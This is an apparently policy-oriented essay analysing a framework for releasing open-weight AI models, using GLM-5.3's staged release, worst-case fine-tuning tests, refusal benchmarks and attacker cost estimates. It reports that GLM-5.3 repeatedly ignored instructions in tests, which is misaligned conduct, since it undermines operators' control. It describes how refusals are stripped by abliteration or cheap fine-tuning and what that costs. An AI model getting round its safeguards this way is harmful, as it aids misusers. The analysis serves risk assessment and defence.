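The first three dimensions determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the first amount exceeds the second. Tse and colleagues give no way to calculate either amount, and they recommend a single overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension.

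Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Under the framework, the same model could be acceptable in a well-defended society but not in a poorly defended one. But published weights reach every country at once, and Tse and colleagues don't specify whose defences should count. A cautious developer would have to consider the places least able to cope.

Open weights can also improve resilience by giving defenders a model they can run and adapt. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the guardrails on American models hindered the investigation. The same article mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Tse and colleagues accept that the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access to new capabilities.

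### Attackers and release zones

To judge the threat source, a developer has to know who could realistically use the weights. Tse and colleagues distinguish at least four kinds of actor.

| Actor | What they can do with published weights |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the model and try published jailbreaks or other ready-made bypasses |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model with public tools on a single machine |
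| Professional teams | Retrain the whole model and build agents around it |
| Well-resourced actors | Do all this with private data and resources comparable to a developer's |

A developer that publishes weights can't choose which of these groups can use them, and modified copies spread from the more skilled groups to ordinary users.

The developer then places the model in one of three zones, which determine the release decision.

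| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for modified versions | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with protections from the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages or restrict access, for example to vetted researchers or through a programming interface |
| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

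The condition for the green zone explicitly covers copies that people have fine-tuned for harm or stripped of refusals. A developer therefore can't put a model in that zone just because the original refuses dangerous requests. The frameworks from Amazon, Meta and Google DeepMind are unclear on this point. If a developer learns after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the response depends largely on hosting sites and other organisations.

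### Measuring the most an attacker could extract

Under the framework's first central rule, developers should assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They may assess a closed model as the public will use it, with its refusals and monitoring in place. Tse and colleagues recommend simulating attacks on the weights and giving auditors full access, and they say worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before release.

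Z.AI's own models show how demanding this rule is. According to Z.AI's model card *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from later training. That training raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, another test of writing exploits, the number of tasks solved within six hours rose from 39 to 130 out of 869.

The framework's well-resourced actor has resources comparable to a developer's, so a worst-case rating of GLM-5.2 in June should probably have used a score of about 54% on ExploitBench, more than twice the published version's score.

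Z.AI writes in the model card that hacking ability grew faster than it had expected during this training. If the developer was surprised, a tester with two weeks and a modest budget is unlikely to find the model's maximum hacking ability. A simulated attack can only establish what the testers managed to extract, although Tse and colleagues describe such attacks as giving a tighter upper bound on what people could extract.

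The rule also needs a limit on the attacker's budget. OpenAI assumed an attacker who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch, but the well-resourced actor in this framework may be able to. The published weights would then only save that actor time and money.

### Whether a lower threshold counts the same danger twice

Under the second central rule, an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one. Applying both rules could count the removal of safeguards twice.

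Let r be the model's score as released, g the points an attacker could add by modifying it, and T the threshold for a closed model. Under the first rule, the open-weight model crosses the threshold if

r + g > T

Tse and colleagues state the second rule in terms of capability as released. If the margin is m, the model crosses if

r > T − m

The two versions are the same test if m equals g. If both are 12 and the threshold is 60, a model that scores 50 as released and 62 after modification crosses it on either version, because 62 is above 60 and 50 is above 48. The second version would then be a shortcut for a developer that hadn't tested a modified copy.

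Applying both adjustments in full would be a mistake because it would count the same 12 points twice, once in the score and again in the threshold. A model that scores 40 as released and 52 after modification would exceed the lowered threshold of 48, although no attacker in the example could raise its score to the original threshold of 60.

Tse and colleagues give two reasons for the lower threshold: people can use an open-weight model in more varied and less controlled settings, and a wider range of actors can modify it. The worst-case score already includes the capability those actors gain by modifying the model, but not how many people will use that capability or how often someone will stop them. These are separate reasons for a lower threshold.

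Suppose attackers jailbreak a closed model and modify an open-weight model, then make 200 attempts with each. With either model, 10% of the attempts that go ahead succeed. The company that runs the closed model notices three-quarters of the attempts and closes the accounts in time, so 50 go ahead and about five succeed. Nobody monitors the open-weight model, so all 200 go ahead and about 20 succeed. To keep the expected number of successes at five, the success rate with the open-weight model would have to be 2.5%, or 1.25% if publishing the weights also doubled the number of attempts.

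This justifies a lower threshold even when the developer has fully accounted for the removal of safeguards. But the framework lets a developer assess a closed model with its monitoring switched on. If that test already reflected account closures, lowering the open-weight threshold because of them would count monitoring twice. Still, a test of a few hours probably misses most of what staff would notice over several weeks, so some allowance for monitoring is reasonable.

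The argument that open-weight models reach a wider range of actors is weaker than it looks, because a popular closed chatbot may have far more users than an open-weight model that needs data-centre hardware. Publication mainly adds people whom the company would have banned, or who wouldn't risk being watched. There may be few of them, but they are more likely than the average user to intend harm.

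The number of attackers also matters more for some harms than others. Hacking attempts take little effort, so even a low success rate can produce many victims. If a model can't get anyone past an essential step in making a biological weapon, giving it to more people doesn't create a weapon. The framework applies the same lower-threshold rule to every kind of misuse, but it should probably lower the threshold more for hacking than for a task with such a bottleneck.

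Uncertainty is another good reason for a margin, because attackers may find better methods after publication. A margin for risks the tests missed doesn't count any risk twice. Tse and colleagues recognise that estimates of residual risk are less certain for open-weight models, and they want developers to report that uncertainty.

There is still a risk of double counting because the framework recommends a lower threshold under three of its dimensions. It does so under deployment environment because nobody controls the model after release, under threat source because every kind of actor can get it, and under enabling capability for both reasons. A developer that lowered the threshold separately for each dimension would penalise the model repeatedly for the same facts. It could instead test a modified copy and lower the threshold once, by a margin with stated amounts for the lack of monitoring,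 additional attackers and possible errors in the test.

### A margin without a number

The framework doesn't specify how large the margin should be or how to choose it, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both claim to have followed the rule. For example, if the threshold for a closed model is 60 and an open-weight model scores 55 after modification, a developer with a margin of four points could publish it, while one with a margin of six would hold it back.

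A single margin for all models would be hard to defend, since a five-point difference can mean very different things on different tests. But each developer could commit to its own margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, a company that wants to publish can look at the results first and then choose a margin that favors publication.

The margin can also change. Tse and colleagues suggest that thresholds could rise if the open-source community gets better at identifying threats, and they ask developers to review whether small increases across successive releases have added up. In their framework, the amount of testing also depends on how a model compares with the best closed models, so one that is well below them needs only lighter checks. This is risky when the best closed models are themselves dangerous, because a much weaker model can still help someone attack a company.

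### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues leave this and what they call systemic risks out of the risks they adapt for open weights, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes these risks worse than releasing a closed model does. They plan to add them if such evidence appears.

The new framework adopts the general framework's red lines, including one for loss of control, so a developer should still hold back a model that crosses that line. But the new framework gives no guidance on whether to leave a larger margin because the weights will be public.

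Most of the evidence so far is about how models behave, which needn't depend on how developers release them. For example, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. A closed model with the same training could do that too, but the company running it could then shut it down on its own servers, which it couldn't do with everyone's copies of an open-weight model. This is a plausible reason for more caution with open weights, though it concerns the response to an incident more than the chance of one.

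### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of choosing a safer release method. Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks. During that time, it limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, as KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports.

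*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the refusal training is part of the weights. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after publication.

The testers included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) describes their work as intensive red-teaming, which usually means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. But the results it reports are 2,436 flaws that the testers found in 269 software projects with the model's help. These results are evidence of GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws, but they don't measure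 how well its safeguards resist attack.

Those results were also public by the time the two-week delay began. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.AI launched its public ledger of the flaws alongside the model. The results therefore can't have come from the additional safety evaluation that Z.AI gave as its reason for the delay.

Z.AI published the weights on the evening of 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) repeats the company's statement that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation but gives no results. The model card lists scores for programming, general agent work and hacking, but none for refusals or jailbreaks. It also has no results for a modified version of the model, which the framework's first rule would require.

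IT之家 also reports that the licence requires a security review only for organisations that have annual revenue above $10 billion and want to offer the model as a service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the licence as MIT, a standard open-source licence with no such condition. Either licence would do little to stop a criminal group.

The main outside assessments came later. CAISI published its results 20 days after the weights were released. Twelve days after that, Fasano and colleagues reported how easily they had bypassed the safeguards. In late October, AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute reported that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code,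 according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Giving these evaluators the weights at the start of the two-week delay might not have been enough, since even CAISI took almost three weeks.

The delay was still a change in practice. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Wagner isn't impartial, because he commented on drafts of the framework that Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI. Tse and colleagues write that Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but the source they cite is Z.AI's own statement of 14 August, made before the additional two weeks began.

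### Whether staging lowers the final risk

During the two weeks, staging reduced the risk because fewer people could use the model's most dangerous functions and Z.AI could monitor them. Once the weights were public, those controls did not apply to downloaded copies. The model's Hugging Face page has recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month, although one person can account for several. Within weeks, someone was selling a modified version.

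The restricted stage lowers the final risk only if it leads to a change that lasts after the stage ends. For example, the developer might find a problem and retrain the model, or decide not to publish it. Z.AI said it was using the time to strengthen its safeguards, but it published no comparison of the model before and after. The later bypass results give little reason to think any improvement made the refusals hard to remove.

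Z.AI also seems to have fixed the release date early. It gave a two-week timetable at launch, and three days before the release, Semafor's *Anticipated release of China’s Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) reported that the weights would come out that Friday, which they did. Z.AI may have been ready to cancel if the tests had gone badly, but it didn't publish what result would have made it cancel.

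Staging can also lower the final risk by giving defenders time to fix software. Flaws they fix during the restricted stage stay fixed after publication, at least on systems whose owners install the update. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. That programme had been running for about five months by then, and Anthropic didn't have to publish the weights afterwards.

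The two-week delay added little to the time defenders already had. If GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by the four to seven months that AISI had found for earlier open-weight models, the delay lengthened that time by about 7% to 12%. Many organisations need longer than two weeks to install an update, and GLM-5.3 is particularly good at turning known flaws into attacks on systems that haven't been updated.

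Tse and colleagues don't say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in. If it was green, Z.AI could have published the weights immediately, and the delay was an additional precaution. If it was yellow, the risk should have fallen before the model became available to everyone without restrictions. The framework doesn't require a model to pass a test before moving to the next stage, so a developer could wait and then publish a yellow-zone model in full even if its risk hadn't changed.

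## Should capability alone set the risk level?

Under the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework, developers make one overall judgement of a model's risk. In the cases so far, developers and government evaluators had very different evidence for that judgement because they tested different versions of the models and left different safeguards in place.

| Model | Tester | What the tester measured | Safeguards that counted | What followed |
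|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | Amazon | The served model | Refusals, filters and monitoring | Amazon offered it only as a service |
| gpt-oss | Wallace and colleagues | Copies without refusals, trained further on biology or hacking | No refusals | OpenAI published the weights |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | The published models | Refusals | No release decision, as the weights were already public |
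| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | The published model | Refusals, tested against prompts only | No release decision, as the weights were already public |
| Kimi K3 | AISI and CAISI | The hosted model's hacking ability | Refusals, which blocked little | Moonshot published the weights |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | The unmodified model's abilities | Refusals, with no published test results | Z.AI published the weights after two weeks |
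| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Builds with and without hacking data | Removal of hacking data | Moonshot published the filtered build |
| Ergo | Amazon | General ability, in the launch figures | Unclear | Amazon published the weights |

Every model in the table except Nova Premier is now public. That doesn't prove the ratings were too lenient, since a company that decides not to publish a model's weights has little reason to announce the decision.

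Of these testers, only OpenAI rated copies that don't refuse. The copies were below its High threshold, so OpenAI didn't have to decide whether to release a model that reached it. It is still unknown what a developer would do if a worst-case test put its model over the threshold.

### Rating worst-case capability alone

Under the simplest rule, a developer would remove the refusals from a copy of the model, train the copy further on dangerous tasks and rate the model by what the copy can do. The main reason for this rule is that overrating a harmless model only delays its release, but a developer can't recall a dangerous model that it underrated and released. The rule also leaves out the estimates that a company eager to release a model could most easily skew in its own favour, such as how many people would misuse it.

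But a tester can't measure capability without making assumptions about the attacker. Zhang asks, for example, whether an evaluation should give a model five attempts at a task or 100. A model with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and an 87% chance in 100. The right number of attempts depends on how much time and money the attacker has.

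The rule could also become too strict to use. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but can't show it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers could publish only models that tests had cleared completely, they might soon be unable to publish any strong model.

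That would have drawbacks. People adapt open-weight models to minority languages and specialised work, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and run them on their own machines to keep sensitive data private. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the processors that AI needs. For many other countries, downloading an open-weight model is one of the few ways to have AI under their own control.

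Gomes also argues that restricting weights without good alternatives would push people towards channels that nobody audits. The evidence for this is weaker, and part of it concerns export controls on hardware, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Also, someone who runs an open-weight model privately is already unmonitored, so withholding the next model wouldn't make that person harder to monitor.

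### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Customers of some companies can fine-tune a closed model on their own examples through a programming interface, without access to the weights. Gomes argues that restricting open weights therefore misses the more basic weakness, fine-tuning itself. In one experiment Gomes describes, researchers undermined the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuning also worked on Meta's open-weight Llama-2.

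The experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, so it doesn't show how well companies screen fine-tuning requests today. It is still a good reason to test closed models more thoroughly. If customers can fine-tune a model, its developer should rate the risk of a version that someone has fine-tuned for misuse with the developer's normal screening in place.

The experiment is a poor reason to rate open-weight models more leniently. A company can inspect the examples a customer uploads, keep its classifiers running on the customised version, close accounts, and stop offering fine-tuning if people abuse it.

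An attacker who fine-tunes a closed model also can't upload the result for others to download. Everyone who wants a version without refusals has to repeat the fine-tuning on the company's servers. A closed model's refusals can therefore keep some of their value after someone finds a way to remove them.

### Rating marginal risk

The case for rating marginal risk is that if attackers can already download an equally good model, withholding a new one protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of a useful tool.

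This reasoning shaped US policy in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) studied the question under an executive order from President Joe Biden. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers restricting weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. In July, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring, with no restrictions on the models then available, but wanted the government to keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later.

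NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- Making the weights public increases the risk compared with keeping a similar model closed.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
- The risk comes from future releases and goes beyond what weights already in circulation allow.

Most public comments to NTIA supported judging open models this way. But NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another. It also said that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

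President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note, but developers still use the same kind of reasoning. OpenAI partly justified publishing gpt-oss by comparing it with rival open-weight models, and Amazon's thresholds apply only to the help a model gives beyond what public tools offer.

The main objection is risk creep, in which small increases in risk build up over successive releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring how much each release adds.

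Open-weight models improved fast enough in the summer of 2026 to make this a practical concern. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored about 24%, Kimi K3 32% and GLM-5.3 54%, and the weights of all three came out within about ten weeks. Z.AI reported the GLM-5.3 score itself, so the comparison is approximate.

Suppose a rule had let developers publish any model that scored no more than ten points above the best open-weight model available. Kimi K3 would have passed and GLM-5.3 would have failed. But Z.AI could have avoided the limit by publishing two intermediate versions first, because each of the three releases would have raised the top score by only about 7.5 points. A limit on the total score wouldn't have this loophole.

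A moving baseline also gives the least cautious developer too much influence. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. After that, the cautious company's model adds little marginal risk, so the rule no longer gives the company a reason to withhold it.

Comparisons of capability can also miss increases in risk that come from lower prices. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that two models both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. With $1,000, an attacker could run 80 such tasks on Opus 4.5 or about 3,600 on V4-Pro. A release may therefore let attackers make many more attempts for the same money, even if it doesn't let them do harder tasks.

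Marginal risk therefore helps estimate how much good withholding a particular model would do, but it can't establish whether the total risk is acceptable, because a model can add almost nothing to a risk that is already too high.

### A separate rating for refusals

A worst-case score treats a model that refuses nearly every harmful request the same as one that refuses none. Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit based in London, has built a benchmark that rates refusals directly. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports results for 27 models on almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist activity. Two were open-weight models whose refusals had been removed by abliteration.

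| Result | Share |
|---|---|
| Responses that fully refused | 57% |
| Responses that began with a refusal and then gave the content anyway | 15% |
| Responses that gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds | About a third |
| Compliance before and after the tester presented the same request as research | 17% and 42% |
| Compliance by the two modified models | 89% and 100% |

The first three rows include the modified models, so they slightly understate how well refusals worked in the standard models. If every model got the same number of prompts, the 25 standard models fully refused about 61% of them, which means they did not fully refuse almost four in ten even before anyone tampered with the weights.

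Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked at the bottom with the abliterated copies. Whether a model's weights were public didn't explain the ranking.

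Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, argues that differences like these deserve their own rating. A developer may be unable to remove dangerous knowledge without making its product worse, but it can make the model less willing to help a terrorist. He also wants separate scores for willingness and for how much the answers help, because a model that agrees to everything but gives bad advice has a different fault from one with expert knowledge and weak refusals.

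A rating based only on worst-case capability would give developers no credit for fixing weak refusals. Those fixes matter even for open-weight models because many users, as Bengio and colleagues note, lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. A company choosing a model for a public chatbot also needs to know how the model will respond to customers.

The benchmark's own results are the best argument against using such a rating to measure release risk. Standard models differed widely in how often they complied, but the two modified ones complied with nearly everything. A high refusal score is therefore a poor guide to what a modified copy of the same model would do. Tech Against Terrorism recognises the problem and urges governments to treat the spread of abliterated models as a major national security concern.

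The scores are probably too favourable even for standard models. The tests used English prompts with no follow-up questions, and covered only 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the organisation has identified.

It might be more informative to rate refusals by how much it costs to defeat them. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) takes this approach, estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An open-weight model's rating would be the cost of the cheapest method, including abliteration. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals, so they should be rated no higher than that amount. Someone who downloads an already modified copy pays nothing to remove them.

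### How many misusers refusals stop

An invented example shows when refusals should count toward a model's risk rating. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse an open-weight model. Of these, 5% can remove its refusals on their own, and refusals stop 90% of the rest. Then suppose somebody uploads a copy without refusals, and 80% of the people who couldn't remove them find it.

| How they get help | No modified copy | Modified copy in circulation |
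|---|---|---|
| Remove the refusals themselves | 50 | 50 |
| Find the modified copy | 0 | 760 |
| Get past the refusals with prompts | 95 | 19 |
| Total | 145 | 829 |

The number of people that refusals stop is

N × (1 − s) × (1 − f) × b

where N is the number of would-be misusers, s is the share who can remove refusals, f is the share of the others who find a modified copy, and b is the share of those remaining whom refusals block. In the example, refusals stop 855 people before the copy appears and 171 afterwards, although the original model hasn't changed.

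This matters a great deal for harms that grow with the number of attackers, such as fraud and routine hacking. If everyone who gets help harms two people on average, there are 290 victims without the modified copy and 1,658 with it. Refusals that stop most people prevent much of this harm, and a modified copy undoes most of that benefit.

Some harms require rare skill but only one attacker, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Suppose each of the 50 skilled people has a 2% chance of success with the model's help, and each of the others who gets help has a one in 100,000 chance. The 2% is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. The chance that at least one person succeeds is 63.6% without the modified copy and 63.9% with it. Refusals make almost no difference here because the people most likely to succeed can remove them.

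That result depends on unskilled people having almost no chance even with help. If the model were good enough to raise their chance to one in 1,000, the modified copy would increase the overall risk from about 67% to 83%. Several developers' biology thresholds concern this kind of help to novices. For a model over such a threshold, refusals could matter even for a harm that needs only one attacker, but only while modified copies stayed hard to find.

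Modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, so a developer can't expect them to stay rare. Hosting sites can still make them harder to find. If takedowns reduced the share of people who find a modified copy from 80% to 40%, the number who get help would fall from 829 to 487. A developer that wants its model's refusals to lower the risk rating would therefore need evidence of how quickly hosting sites remove modified copies, as well as a good refusal score.

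### Attackers' resources and society's defences

The example so far has counted people and their chances of success. A fuller estimate would also include the damage from each success and how much of it society's defences prevent. For each kind of attacker, the expected harm is

H = n × h × p × L × (1 − d)

where n is the number of attackers, h is the share who get help from the model, p is the chance that an attacker with help succeeds, L is the damage from a success, and d is the share of that damage which defences prevent. Worst-case capability mainly affects p, and refusals affect h. Two equally capable models could therefore pose very different risks if one costs far more to run, or if defenders have already fixed the flaws that it could exploit.

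Tse and colleagues favour this broader kind of judgement, and their lower threshold for open-weight models roughly accounts for some of these factors.

The cost of running the largest models is a good test of how much attackers' limited resources should lower the risk rating. Ergo needs up to eight data-centre processors, and eight would cost roughly $400 to $1,000 a day at $2 to $5 per processor-hour. Kimi K3.1 Pro is more than twice Ergo's size even when heavily compressed. These costs rule out most people who would misuse a model casually.

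A modest professional operation remains possible. Zhang describes a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, whose second-lowest level is a lone security professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Such a person could pay $4,400 to remove the refusals from a model like GLM-5.3 and have enough left to rent eight processors for between six days and two weeks.

Many attackers wouldn't need to rent machines. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at Z.AI's prices. If somebody sold access to a modified copy at a similar price, customers could make ten attempts for less than $500.

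The protection that expense provides also weakens over time. Hardware costs fall by about 30% a year, according to figures Gomes cites from Stanford University's AI Index. At that rate, the cost of running the same weights would halve in two years. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls much faster, partly because smaller models catch up with larger ones. The cost of GPT-3.5-level performance fell more than 280-fold in under two years. A developer that counts expense as a safeguard should therefore state how long it expects the protection to last.

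Any such estimate also needs a clear description of the attackers, which Zhang found missing from many safety frameworks. Of the twelve companies Zhang compared, Magic, which builds AI for programming, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or hacking. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little on the subject, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

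Society's defences are even harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues divide them into measures that resist an attack, absorb it, help people recover from it, and help them adapt for the future. For example, organisations can keep offline backups and split up their networks so that an intruder can't reach everything. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* suggests that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

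So far, there is little evidence of how well most of these measures work against attackers who use AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate known funding commitments for resilience at tens of millions of dollars, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. Zhang cites an early poll in which a growing number of experts expected AI to favour attackers over defenders in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

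These uncertainties multiply, so if a developer's estimates of the number of attackers, the share who get help, their chance of success and the effect of defences could each be wrong by a factor of three, the total could be wrong by a factor of 81. A company that wanted to publish the model could reach almost any conclusion by choosing a favourable value for each estimate, without any single assumption looking absurd.

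The broader estimate is still worth making, because capability alone doesn't show whether society is ready for a danger. But the estimate is too uncertain to justify overruling a worst-case test that puts a model above a threshold for severe harm. To limit wishful thinking, a developer could count only defences that are already in place and tested. For example, if the main concern is flaws in widely used software, the developer could wait to publish the weights until it has confirmed that most organisations have installed the fixes.
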